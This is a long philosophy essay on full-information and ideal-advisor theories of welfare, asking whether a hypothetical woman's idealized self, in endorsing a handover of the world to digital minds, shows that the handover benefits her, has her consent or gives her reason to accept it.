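# Whether an Idealized Self's Verdicts Bind the Actual Person

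## What does it mean to let an idealized self decide for a person?

Several philosophers have held that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them without mistakes. The actual person is who she is now, with her present knowledge, desires and commitments. Her idealized self is the hypothetical, better-informed version of her, and idealization is the procedure that turns the actual person into the idealized one. Theories differ over how much this procedure includes (information only, or also sharper reasoning, or vivid acquaintance with other lives) and over which question to put to the idealized self.

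Idealized-self theories are theories of welfare. They concern what makes a person's own life go better for her, which is narrower than what would be best for the world or what morality requires. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Objective-list theorists think certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists think the best life is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest form of the desire theory, on which getting what one wants is good in itself and failing to get it is bad in itself. Desire theorists introduce idealized selves because this simplest form quickly fails.

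### When better information improves a desire

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a guest who asks for a glass of orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisoned. The guest doesn't want to die, so pouring the juice would fulfill the request without helping them. In a milder case from the same article, the juice has run out, and the host brings lemonade, guessing that the guest would have asked for it had they known. Neither case takes much theory, because the guest wanted a pleasant drink and was mistaken about what was in the refrigerator.

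*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Learning a single fact wouldn't correct this desire; she would need to know what years of living with him would be like. In another of Sobel's cases, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it. So people can want things that would do them no good and fail to want things that would. In both cases, the informed desire looks like a better guide than the actual one.

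### From Mill's judges to Railton's formula

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill proposed that one of two pleasures is more desirable if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it". If these judges disagree, the majority decides, and Mill allows no appeal beyond them because nobody else knows both pleasures. A fool who would rather stay a fool can't judge, since he has tried only one of the two lives. The clause about moral obligation matters a good deal. Someone might prefer nursing in a war zone to an easier job because she thinks she ought to do it, and Mill does not want that preference to settle which of the two is more enjoyable.

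Mill's judges are real people other than the person whose good is in question. Later writers replaced them with one hypothetical judge, an informed version of that same person. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed such accounts.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick defined a person's good by revising Hobbes's claim that a man's good is whatever he desires. People drink champagne that they know will disagree with them, and Sidgwick observed that they foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance. He therefore first defined the desirable as what a person would desire, supposing it within reach, given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. This definition still leaves out the consequences of pursuing it. Nor could Sidgwick judge those consequences by whether a man later regrets his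 choice, because some ways of living change what a man is able to want, and he may die as contented as a pig when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good, all things taken together, as whatever he would want and pursue *now* if he could foresee accurately where every course open to him leads and imagine each outcome fully enough to be moved by it.

Sidgwick called this definition admissible but preferred another, on which my good on the whole is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. If I instead had an equal concern for all existence, what I would desire is good on the whole, rather than any particular person's good. The same person could endorse something under the second condition and reject it under the first.

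In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt replaced Sidgwick's act of imagination with a psychological procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Without a therapist, the person confronts her desires with the relevant information, repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. A desire counts as rational if it remains afterward. Brandt wanted the reflection to be value-free, relying only on facts and logic. A longing for promotion might fade once someone has pictured an ordinary day in the new job often enough, but if it persists, it counts as rational.

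The formula at the centre of most of the later argument is the one that Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, set out. It has three steps:

1. Take an actual individual, A. Give A "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information, covering both particular facts and the laws of nature, about A's own body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history. The result is A+, who makes no errors in fitting means to ends.
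2. Ask A+ which desires, or more generally which pursuits, he would want his non-idealized self to have "were he to find himself in the actual condition and circumstances of A". The facts about A and his situation that lie behind the answer give A what Railton calls an objective interest.
3. Something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) quotes a short statement of Railton's account from his companion essay "Facts and Values". On this account, a person's good consists in what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality.

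Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell, and milk would make his stomach worse. His idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows all this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus would still want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, whatever he craves.

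Sobel treats the whole family of views as subjectivist about welfare, meaning that things are good for a person *because* of her own attitudes towards them. Railton, though, denies that Lonnie-Plus's wanting makes the fluids good for Lonnie. On his view, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make them good, and those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want them. Whether idealized desires make things good is part of a larger dispute over why those desires should count at all.

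A full-information theory is any view on which full information determines a person's good in this way. Philosophers still debate these theories. Zhuang (2025) objects to Railton's version in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, while *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* replies to five prominent objections to the wider family.

### Copying the idealized self, or taking its advice

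Railton's second step involves an odd doubling of desire, because the idealized self, A+, says what he would want himself to want if he were in the actual person's position. A simpler theory would count whatever A+ wants for himself as good for the actual person too, so she would in effect copy his desires.

Railton explains in a footnote why A's good can't be what A+, the fully informed version of A, wants for himself. A+ presumably wants no more information, since he knows he already has all of it. But A may need information badly. Suppose A has to choose between two medical treatments and has not yet asked about side effects. If A's good were what A+ wants for himself, asking the doctor would do A no good, which is absurd.

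Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining an actual fact in terms of what would be true under some condition, while overlooking that the condition would change that fact. Here the condition is full information, which would change whether A has any use for information.

The advice version, called the ideal advisor theory, avoids this problem because the idealized self keeps its knowledge and says what it wants for the actual person in her actual condition. A+ can therefore want A to ask the doctor. Shemmer gives a more everyday example. An idealized self that has tasted many good wines wants an expensive bottle for itself, but it does not want the actual person to want one, because it knows that her palate would get too little out of the wine to justify the price.

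The doubled question apparently does not remove all interference. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), records a counterexample from a philosophy class. A's strongest desire is that his mind never decline, and he wants to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was. Railton's idealization adds only information and competence about means, so it need not remove this desire, and A+ may share it. For A+, being in A's condition would mean a catastrophic loss of intelligence, so he would want to die if he were in it. But A is as intelligent as he ever was, and the advice to die reflects only the gap in intelligence between him and A+.

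The post offers two repairs, which grew out of suggestions by Liz Harman. The first holds the object of A's desire fixed, so that A+ wants to be no stupider than A. In the second, A+ reasons on the hypothesis that he is A and always has been, instead of imagining *becoming* A. The second looks more natural, although a commenter doubted that it is well defined, since part of being A is not being A+. Railton had anticipated the general difficulty. He compared it to a scientific instrument disturbing what it measures, and urged caution about any claim about someone's interests that ignores the disturbance. The wording of the question put to an idealized self can therefore determine whether a person lives or dies.

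### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) applies the same idea to AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to humanity as a whole. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together", so far as their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky offered CEV as an answer to what a very powerful AI should be built to do, not as a theory of welfare. Arbital likewise describes it as an alignment target for an extremely advanced AI, and separates it from the corresponding theory of what "right" means. So someone could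 accept CEV as a sensible instruction for a machine and still deny that a person's own good is whatever her idealized self would want for her, or accept that view of a person's good and reject CEV.

### Minds that would gain more from the world

An informed human being might favour giving up the world because somebody else would get much more out of it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's objection to utilitarianism, in which he imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could actually be super-beneficiaries, for several reasons. Software can be copied quickly and cheaply. A digital mind on fast hardware might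 live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers could give it longer and more intense pleasures than evolution gave humans, or desires that are very easy to satisfy. To illustrate, the paper imagines that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, before counting any difference in quality.

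Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, the simple utilitarian conclusion is to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if humans are no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and they note that many ethical views reject it. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. To a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as the best outcome. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90 percent as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a ten-thousandth of it would be vast. Shulman and Bostrom find the split attractive as a compromise.

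Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that humans should give way to artificial creatures. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant respect, and that leaving out human vices and frailties will be comparatively easy. Shiller also argues that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. In support of this principle of beneficence, Shiller points out that most people think it wrong to enrich the present by wrecking the climate for later generations, even though that policy also affects which individuals are born, and finds no clear distinction between a duty not to make the future worse and a duty to make it better. Because resources are finite and artificial creatures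 could have better lives on less, Shiller concludes that once people can create them, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Under Shiller's proposal, each human generation could be smaller than the one before, with the last humans living in comfort among their artificial successors. Nobody would have to die early, and Shiller does not defend forcing the change on existing people against their wishes. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty, and he allows that a token human population could remain for the sake of diversity. His argument does not rest on what idealized humans would want, but an idealized self might find this sort of reasoning convincing.

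### Mara and her idealized self

Suppose engineers have learned to build super-beneficiaries, and Mara has heard the case for handing the world over to them. She opposes it. She wants human beings to go on existing and running their own affairs, hopes for grandchildren who will do the same, and is not moved by the thought that other minds would enjoy the world more. Mara's idealized self knows everything relevant about the digital minds, human history and Mara, and it reasons without error. When asked about Mara's world as it actually is, it endorses the handover. This endorsement is an assumption of the example, and whether reflection would really lead Mara to it is a separate question.

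Replacement, the handover of the world to other minds, comes in two versions, and Mara rejects both even though her idealized self endorses them. In the small-share version, humans live on with something like the 0.01 percent in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise and control nothing beyond it. Mara might well end up richer than she is today, but she would lose her say in how the world goes, for herself and for everyone after her. In the extinction version, the human population dwindles along the lines Shiller describes. Nobody harms Mara, and she may live a long and pleasant life, but she will have no great-grandchildren, and eventually there will be no people. Most of that loss comes after her death, but it is a loss of things she cares about now.

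### Three things the endorsement might show

A defender of replacement could draw three different conclusions from the idealized self's verdict, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The first is that replacement is *good for Mara*, meaning that her own life would go better. A full-information theory of welfare seems designed to yield this conclusion, but whether it does depends on what the idealized self was endorsing and in what frame of mind. Mill excluded preferences based on moral obligation, and Sidgwick distinguished what a person would want if she considered only her own existence from what she would want if she cared equally about everyone. An idealized self that favours replacement because the digital minds would gain so much seems to have the second kind of preference.

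The second is that Mara *has consented*. Consent is ordinarily something a person does, by saying yes or signing a form, and Mara has said no. What the idealized self supplies is at most hypothetical consent: consent that she has not given but would give under specified conditions. This has no tight connection with welfare. A woman who donates a kidney to a stranger consents to an operation that does her own body no good, and a man who refuses a vaccination that would have protected him has not consented to it. Yudkowsky, for all his interest in extrapolating people's wishes, thought that among humans an informed refusal is final. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. (For a superhuman AI, Yudkowsky added, different precautions apply.)

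The third is that Mara *has reason to accept* replacement, meaning that something counts in favour of her going along with it, even if it doesn't benefit her and she hasn't agreed to it. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends an account on which a person's reasons for action depend on what a more rational version of that person would advise. On Tubert's view these reasons are internal, meaning that they are essentially connected with the agent's motivation. If that is right, the verdict of Mara's idealized self could bear directly on what she has reason to do, rather than only through her welfare or consent.

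Showing Mara that replacement is best overall would not be enough. Railton discusses a character from Hume, the "sensible knave", who understands what justice is and agrees that his own attitude is unjust, but asks, "But what is that to me?" On Railton's reading, the knave has made no mistake about justice. He has only pointed out that meeting a standard is different from having a reason to care about it. Mara is no knave, but she can grant that the world would contain more welfare without her kind in charge and still ask the same question. The reply that she herself would favour replacement if she knew more at least tries to answer it.

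## If an idealized self endorses a sacrifice, is the sacrifice good for the person?

People want many things that have little to do with how their own lives go, and learning more doesn't stop them wanting those things. This is a problem for a full-information theory, which seems to imply that the handover benefits Mara because her idealized self prefers it.

### A father who knows what he is giving up

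In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) objected to theories that identify a person's interest with what he most wants to do, all things considered, when fully informed. His example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. He isn't rich, but he has a huge life insurance policy. After weighing his options, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and all four sons finish college and live happily.

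In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) supposes that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time about the college, got over it, and had a long and satisfying life, while his sons would have done a little less well. The father knows all this and keeps it vividly in mind when he chooses, so he is fully informed, and he still prefers to die. If the best life for him is the one he prefers when fully informed, then the early death was best for him and he sacrificed nothing, which is plainly wrong.

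Overvold's point is that such a theory goes wrong about everyone who has ever knowingly given something up. According to *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, he counts an action as self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, expects to lose well-being by it, and passes up an alternative that she correctly predicts would have served her better. The argument then runs as follows:

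1. If she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
2. If she knows what she is giving up, this want is an informed one.
3. On the theory, whatever she most wants when informed is best for her.
4. So no alternative would have served her better, and she has made no sacrifice.

Overvold uses "want" for any motive, including a sense of duty, and thinks the theories he is attacking use it the same way, so it doesn't help to object that the father acted from duty and not from desire. Richard Brandt, whose earlier account was one of Overvold's targets, came to accept the criticism.

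Mara's idealized self resembles the father because it endorses the handover knowing what she would lose. If full knowledge doesn't make the father's death good for him, it doesn't make Mara's loss good for her.

### A stranger's recovery

The father at least brings about what he wants. Parfit describes a man who meets a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease. The man sympathizes with the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the man never learns that the stranger has recovered. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes the man's life go better, which Parfit finds implausible.

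Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, discusses a man who hopes that a stranger on a train will recover from an illness. Even if the man keeps hoping and hears of the recovery at once, it still seems wrong that he is better off simply because the stranger is well. More information would not solve the problem, because a perfectly informed and rational person can want a stranger to recover. Many sensible desires are for things outside the welfare of the person who has them, which philosophers call the scope problem.

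Good news might make the man happy, and his happiness plausibly does improve his life. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen distinguishes concern for others that affects one's own welfare in this way from concern that does not. Someone who feels sick on learning that others are being tortured shows what Sen calls sympathy. Someone who feels no worse, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, shows commitment. Peacock (2019) examines Sen's account of sympathy closely in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*. Sen regards acting from sympathy as in an important sense egoistic, since other people's pleasure pleases the sympathizer too. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, complicates the distinction by observing that being pained by another's pain is often already part of a moral response.

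If Mara's idealized self favours replacement out of commitment, nothing follows about Mara's welfare, and little more follows if it does so out of sympathy. The idealized self may delight in digital lives that it understands from the inside, but it is hypothetical. The actual Mara, who reads about the digital minds in the newspaper, feels no such delight.

### The handover in numbers

Suppose Mara's welfare is 80 if humans keep the world and 30 if they cede it, and that ceding it gives one digital being 1,000 more than it would otherwise have. Her idealized self gives Mara's own welfare a weight of 1 and the digital being's welfare a weight of *w*. It therefore sets a loss of 50 against a gain of 1,000*w*, and it endorses ceding whenever

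1,000*w* > 50, that is, whenever *w* > 0.05.

Someone who knows these figures and learns of the endorsement can infer that the idealized self gives a unit of the digital being's welfare more than a twentieth of the weight it gives a unit of Mara's. The endorsement doesn't show that 30 is better for Mara than 80.

The threshold is Mara's loss divided by the other being's gain, so it falls as the gain grows. If the digital being gained a million, a weight of 0.00005 would be enough, and an almost entirely selfish idealized self would cede the world to it. An impartial idealized self, with *w* = 1, would accept any loss to Mara smaller than the digital being's gain. With a gain of 1,000, it would let her fall from 80 to minus 900. The endorsement settles which outcome is better for her only if *w* is zero.

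Sobel calls a theory of welfare inclusive if every preference a person has, all things considered, counts towards her own good. If *w* is 0.1, the idealized self scores keeping the world at 80 and ceding it at 30 + (0.1 × 1,000) = 130. An inclusive theorist who treated these scores as Mara's welfare would report that she gained 50 by ceding the world, although her welfare fell from 80 to 30. A planner who then added up everyone's welfare would count the digital being's gain twice, once as its own 1,000 and again as 100 of Mara's supposed welfare.

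An inclusive theorist could object that the figures of 80 and 30 beg the question, because assigning them assumes that Mara's welfare can be measured separately from what she prefers overall. It does assume this, and the reason to accept the assumption is that the father in Overvold's example obviously lost something, even though he preferred to lose it.

Inclusive accounting also puts generous people at a disadvantage. Sobel, drawing on Allan Gibbard, imagines Iago and Desdemona dividing a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would gladly eat it all if it would otherwise go to waste, but she prefers an even split because it is fair. A compromise halfway between their preferences gives her a quarter. If she accepts that morality requires this compromise, and so comes to prefer a quarter, the new halfway point is an eighth, and as this repeats her share shrinks to almost nothing. By the same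 accounting, humans who were willing to share the world with digital minds would get less of it than humans who wanted everything.

### Which desires are about the person herself?

Most desire theorists avoid these results by excluding some desires. The simplest way is to exclude moral ones, as Mill did when he set aside feelings of moral obligation. If Mara's idealized self favours replacement only because it thinks replacement is right, excluding that preference leaves 30 against 80, so the handover is bad for her.

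Not every concern for others is moral, however. Sobel notes that people care about their team, their country or their department beyond any benefit to themselves, and imagines someone who wants to maximize the welfare of everyone named David. This desire is hardly moral, but fulfilling it doesn't seem to benefit the person who has it either. Mara's idealized self might develop a similar attachment to digital minds, perhaps because it thinks of them as humanity's children. If fulfilling any non-moral desire counted toward Mara's welfare, she would benefit from their flourishing.

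Overvold proposed a stricter test, under which a desire bears on a person's self-interest only if its object logically requires her to exist when it comes about. My wish to eat a good meal passes this test, but my wish for a stranger's recovery doesn't, because he can recover whether or not I exist. Overvold later added that the person's own involvement must be the reason for the desire. Otherwise, a desire that "my spouse is happy" would pass merely because I can't have a spouse without existing.

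Digital minds could flourish even if Mara had never lived, so the test excludes her idealized self's desire that they do so. Human beings could also go on without her, and her great-grandchildren could live after her death, so the test excludes her hopes for them too. It still counts her comfort, her freedom and her role in running human affairs while she is alive. She loses that role in the small-share version of replacement. In the extinction version, with a slow decline and a pleasant life for Mara, she might lose very little that Overvold would count, in which case 30 would be far too low a figure for her welfare. Replacement still wouldn't be good for her, but it might be close to neutral.

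The test also includes too much. Sobel points out that a person must exist to do her duty or keep her promise, so someone who most wants to do her duty at great sacrifice would again be serving herself. If Mara's idealized self wanted her to do her duty by stepping aside, stepping aside would count as a benefit to her. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, finds the requirement that the person be alive counterintuitive, and Sobel suspects that it excludes too much, such as a person's wish that her estate be managed well after her death.

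Parfit considers a version he calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines himself as an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for him on this theory, although he wanted the child to live. But if their lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed at something he was trying to do, and his own life has gone worse, even if this happens after his death.

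So for Mara, much depends on what she has done. If she merely hopes that there will always be people, their disappearance resembles the avalanche. If she has spent thirty years training apprentices so that a craft would outlive her, the end of humanity ruins one of her life's projects. Either way, the flourishing of the digital minds is not part of her life story, since she never tried to bring it about.

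Barrett asks for whose sake a person wants something. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the object of the desire may be the same in both cases. On Barrett's account, something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. This fits Mara's case better than Overvold's test does. If her idealized self wants the handover for the sake of the digital minds, or of the world, the handover doesn't thereby benefit her. (Stephen Darwall also relies on wanting things for someone's sake, in his theory of welfare as what one would want for a person out of care for her.)

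Barrett's account might seem circular if wanting something for someone's sake just means wanting it because it is good for them. He replies with the example of a parent who tells a contented but debauched son, "I want you to be a good person", and wants this for the son's sake while granting that it may make him worse off. This reply leaves a difficulty for ideal-advisor theories. Mara's idealized self might, for Mara's sake, want her to be someone who gives way graciously. If this counts as Mara wanting something for herself, Barrett would call it a benefit, as he does when a person wants to be morally upright for her own sake. If the idealized self is more like the parent, satisfying its wish may leave her no better off.

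### Counting satisfactions instead of asking for a verdict

Heathwood counts every desire, but measures how good a life is by adding up how far the person gets what she wants during it, with stronger desires counting for more, rather than by asking her to rank her possible lives. The father's longer life can contain far more satisfaction than the life he chose, so he did make a sacrifice. Heathwood also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she lives in decadence and wants to, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes. In neither life would she have any desires about how the others fare. She chooses toil, knowing that she would get far more of what she wants in the other life.

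So even a theorist who excludes no desires can deny that an informed preference identifies the better life. This tally also counts against replacement for the actual Mara. She has the say she wants in how people live if humans keep the world, but if they cede it, she will go on wanting a say and never get it.

A defender of replacement can change the tally in two ways. One is to count the desires Mara would have at each moment if she were fully informed. If these included a strong desire for digital minds to flourish, ceding the world would satisfy it every day. Heathwood discusses a similar case, in which Alice spends Friday night at a soup kitchen instead of at a disco with her friends. If she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer obvious that she gave up a better night. Likewise, Mara might lose nothing by the handover if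 she longed for it under human rule, but the actual Mara doesn't.

The other way is to give her new desires. Parfit describes an addictive drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain, only an intense craving each morning that a ready supply always satisfies. If we judge a life by adding up satisfied desires, the drug improves the addict's life, and digital rulers could raise Mara's total in the same way. Parfit prefers to consult a person's preferences about her life as a whole, which would rule out the drug. But if these preferences may include concern for others, the father again prefers the shorter life and again loses nothing. Parfit avoids this result by also counting only preferences about the person's own life. A plausible desire theory apparently needs to discount both manufactured cravings and concern for other people.

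Sobel concludes that welfare is only part of what matters to a person. Someone might rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than get an important boost to her career, and Sobel would let an informed person direct whatever weight she has in moral decisions towards the forest. Mara's idealized self might direct hers towards the digital minds, but Sobel denies that this would make their flourishing part of Mara's well-being. Sen objects that other people may not ignore an idealist's well-being just because he is ready to sacrifice himself for a cause. Sobel takes this objection seriously and suggests amending his view so that a person's basic needs always count.

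### Could taking part in a great project benefit her?

People who give up a great deal for a cause sometimes say it was the best thing they ever did, and they may be right about their own welfare. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, starts from the view that achieving one's goals can improve one's life, apart from any good in the achievement or the work itself. He argues that the benefit depends partly on a person's investment in the goal, which consists of what she has sacrificed for it, regardless of how hard she worked. So a doctor who gave up a lucrative practice to help eradicate a disease would gain more from its eradication than an equally hard-working colleague who gave up nothing. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, revises a related view, that it is good for people to realize the goals, activities and relationships they strongly and stably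 identify with.

Someone who had longed and worked for the handover might well benefit in this way. With a benefit of *b*, she comes out ahead only if 30 + *b* is more than 80, so *b* has to exceed 50. A smaller benefit would make up for part of her loss but leave her worse off.

Portmore's proposal suggests that a larger loss would bring a larger *b*. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is always some multiple *k* of what she gives up. If *k* is below 1, she ends up worse off. If *k* is above 1 for everyone, every successful sacrifice leaves the person better off, and self-sacrifice is again possible only when people fail. The defender of replacement therefore has to argue that this project in particular gives its participants more than they give up. The idealized self's endorsement doesn't establish that, since with *w* above 0.05 it would endorse ceding even if *b* were zero.

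The reply is much weaker in Mara's case, because the goal isn't hers. She is like a pacifist whose taxes helped to win a war. The pacifist may be glad of the peace, but she hasn't achieved anything she set out to do. Mara's idealized self would have the goal, but Mara has neither adopted it nor worked towards it. If she has made great sacrifices to campaign for human self-government, the handover also deprives her of an achievement, and on Portmore's view her sacrifices would have made that achievement worth more to her.

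Tomas, by contrast, supports the handover, spends his savings and most of his career preparing for it, and dies ten years before it happens. He can't take pleasure in the result, and under Overvold's test he can't benefit from it, since he no longer exists. Under the Success Theory he can benefit, because his life's work succeeds, just as an exiled parent's efforts can succeed or fail after the parent dies. Barrett is inclined to reject posthumous benefits but thinks a desire theorist could accept them. But if Tomas can benefit after his death, Mara can also be worse off after hers, when the human institutions she spent her life defending end.

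### When ceding the world would make her life better

The handover might still be good for Mara for more ordinary reasons. Digital minds might run the hospitals better than people, prevent wars and free her from work she dislikes. Suppose this raises her welfare under their rule from 30 to 90. Her idealized self could then favour ceding the world even with *w* at zero, much as Railton's Lonnie-Plus favours clear fluids for the dehydrated Lonnie. It would know something about Mara's own life that she doesn't, and here a full-information theory gives a plausible answer. The figure of 90 must account for everything she would lose, including her say in public affairs.

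Guilt can also affect whether giving something up is a sacrifice. Heathwood considers a person who would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that he is better off giving, and concludes that his gift is not a sacrifice. Someone who would feel that guilty about withholding the world from digital minds might be better off giving it up, but Mara would feel no such guilt.

We can tell these cases apart by keeping Mara's prospects the same and supposing that the digital minds would gain nothing from the handover, perhaps because they have no feelings or interests. If her welfare would rise from 80 to 90, her idealized self still has a reason to favour ceding the world. With the original figures of 80 and 30, that reason is gone. The extinction version could also pass this test if Mara and the last human generations lived better under digital care than they would have under human rule, but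 the benefit would come from the care, which they could have had without dying out.

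## Why should an idealized self have authority over the actual one?

Mara's idealized self might tell her that she has good reason to accept the handover even if it does nothing for her own welfare. She could fairly ask why she should listen, since her idealized self's opinions come from a procedure that philosophers designed. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch put a general version of her question to everyone who defines what is good or reasonable by what an idealized person would want.

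### The watch and the time

Someone who tells the time by her watch can improve this method by replacing the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on her watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have any reason to replace the battery, because even a stopped watch would show the correct time.

An ordinary watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch, whereas the imaginary watch's reading makes the time what it is. Subjectivists think that a person's desires constitute her good, or her reasons, yet many of them want to improve those desires first, as if they were an instrument for detecting something else. Enoch asks what entitles them to do this. If Mara's wanting something makes it good for her, it's hard to see what could be wrong with the desires she already has.

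As Sobel summarizes the argument, Enoch considers several answers on the subjectivist's behalf. One is that idealized desires give better results, such as keeping the thirsty guest from drinking the poisoned juice. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but replies that many different theories could match the same verdicts, so a theory needs something more in its favor. If subjectivists start from actual desires and add information only when the results look wrong, the addition is ad hoc.

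David Lewis had suggested another answer, based on how people already think. Someone who is unsure whether a new job would be good for her tries to imagine it in detail, and she trusts the desire she ends up with more than the one she started with. Enoch accepts this description, but he thinks people take this care because they believe, truly or falsely, that there are independent facts about value, and they are trying to detect those facts more accurately.

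Enoch concedes that his argument does no damage to a revisionary subjectivism, which holds that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers an improved version that keeps what is worth keeping. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the concession applies to a good part of what Enoch set out to criticize.

Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends a revisionary theory by comparing reasons with colors. Colors seem to belong to objects themselves, but some philosophers think the science of vision shows that objects have them only in relation to creatures who can see. On that view, lettuce is green because ordinary perceivers see it as green in normal light. The perceivers' responses constitute the color, and it still makes sense to specify good conditions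 for looking. Jurjako concludes that idealization doesn't need independent facts. It needs only a difference between how things seem and how they are, so that people can make mistakes. (He also offers a route without any revision, citing studies in which ordinary people's judgments don't clearly presuppose objective norms.)

Attila Tanyi, one of Jurjako's critics, doubts the comparison because we could revise our view of colors and lose nothing important, whereas reasons that depended on our responses might lose their authority. Jurjako isn't very worried by this, and I think the comparison answers Enoch's general challenge. It helps less with Mara, because people ordinarily see in normal light but nobody has ever had full information. The color case supports consulting Mara when she is sober, rested and not deceived, which is very different from consulting someone who knows everything.

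### Tasting before choosing

Sobel's own reply to Enoch begins with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavor a taster likes best, an experimenter might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. The experimenter can do all this without knowing which flavor she will prefer. The precautions ensure that she responds to what each flavor actually tastes like, and they don't presuppose that one flavor is the right one for her to like.

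Sobel thinks full information plays the same role in larger choices. Idealization reveals facts about what each option would be like, including what it would be like to live through it. So the procedure does track something independent, namely ordinary facts about the options, but the person's response to those facts still constitutes her good.

Sobel adds that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, not for its actual object. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and that marriage isn't available. He also doubts that theorists chose full information in order to rig the results. What a fully informed person would want is notoriously hard to know, so theorists who hoped to rig the results would have picked a standard with more predictable results.

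Ice cream is an easy case, though, because someone choosing a flavor already wants one she will enjoy, so the test may only show her the means to an end she already had. On Donald Hubin's similar theory, only actual desires for things as ends have authority, and disappointment at getting something is a sign that the person never wanted it as an end. Sobel answers that Enoch can't rely on this theory, because Enoch asks Hubin the same question he asks everyone else, which is why some desires count and others don't. That is a fair point against Enoch, but Mara can still adopt Hubin's position. She wants human beings to run their own affairs for its own sake, and Hubin's theory gives her no reason to defer unless she would be disappointed to get this.

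Enoch also thinks that actual desires are the natural default for a subjectivist, since subjectivism is appealing because it connects a person's good with who she is now. Sobel replies that people don't usually regard their better-informed desires as foreign to them. Visitors to a town, for example, happily ask the locals where to eat. But Mara is much further from her idealized self than a visitor is from a local, and gaps that large give rise to the alienation objection, which holds that nothing can be good for a person if she couldn't come to care about it. Enoch's reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the fact that philosophers who reduce normative facts to our responses rarely let all our actual responses count.

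Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be, and that subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. In Mara's case, idealization could mean telling her what digital minds are like, or helping her work out which of her present attitudes she really stands by. The second might strengthen her opposition to the handover.

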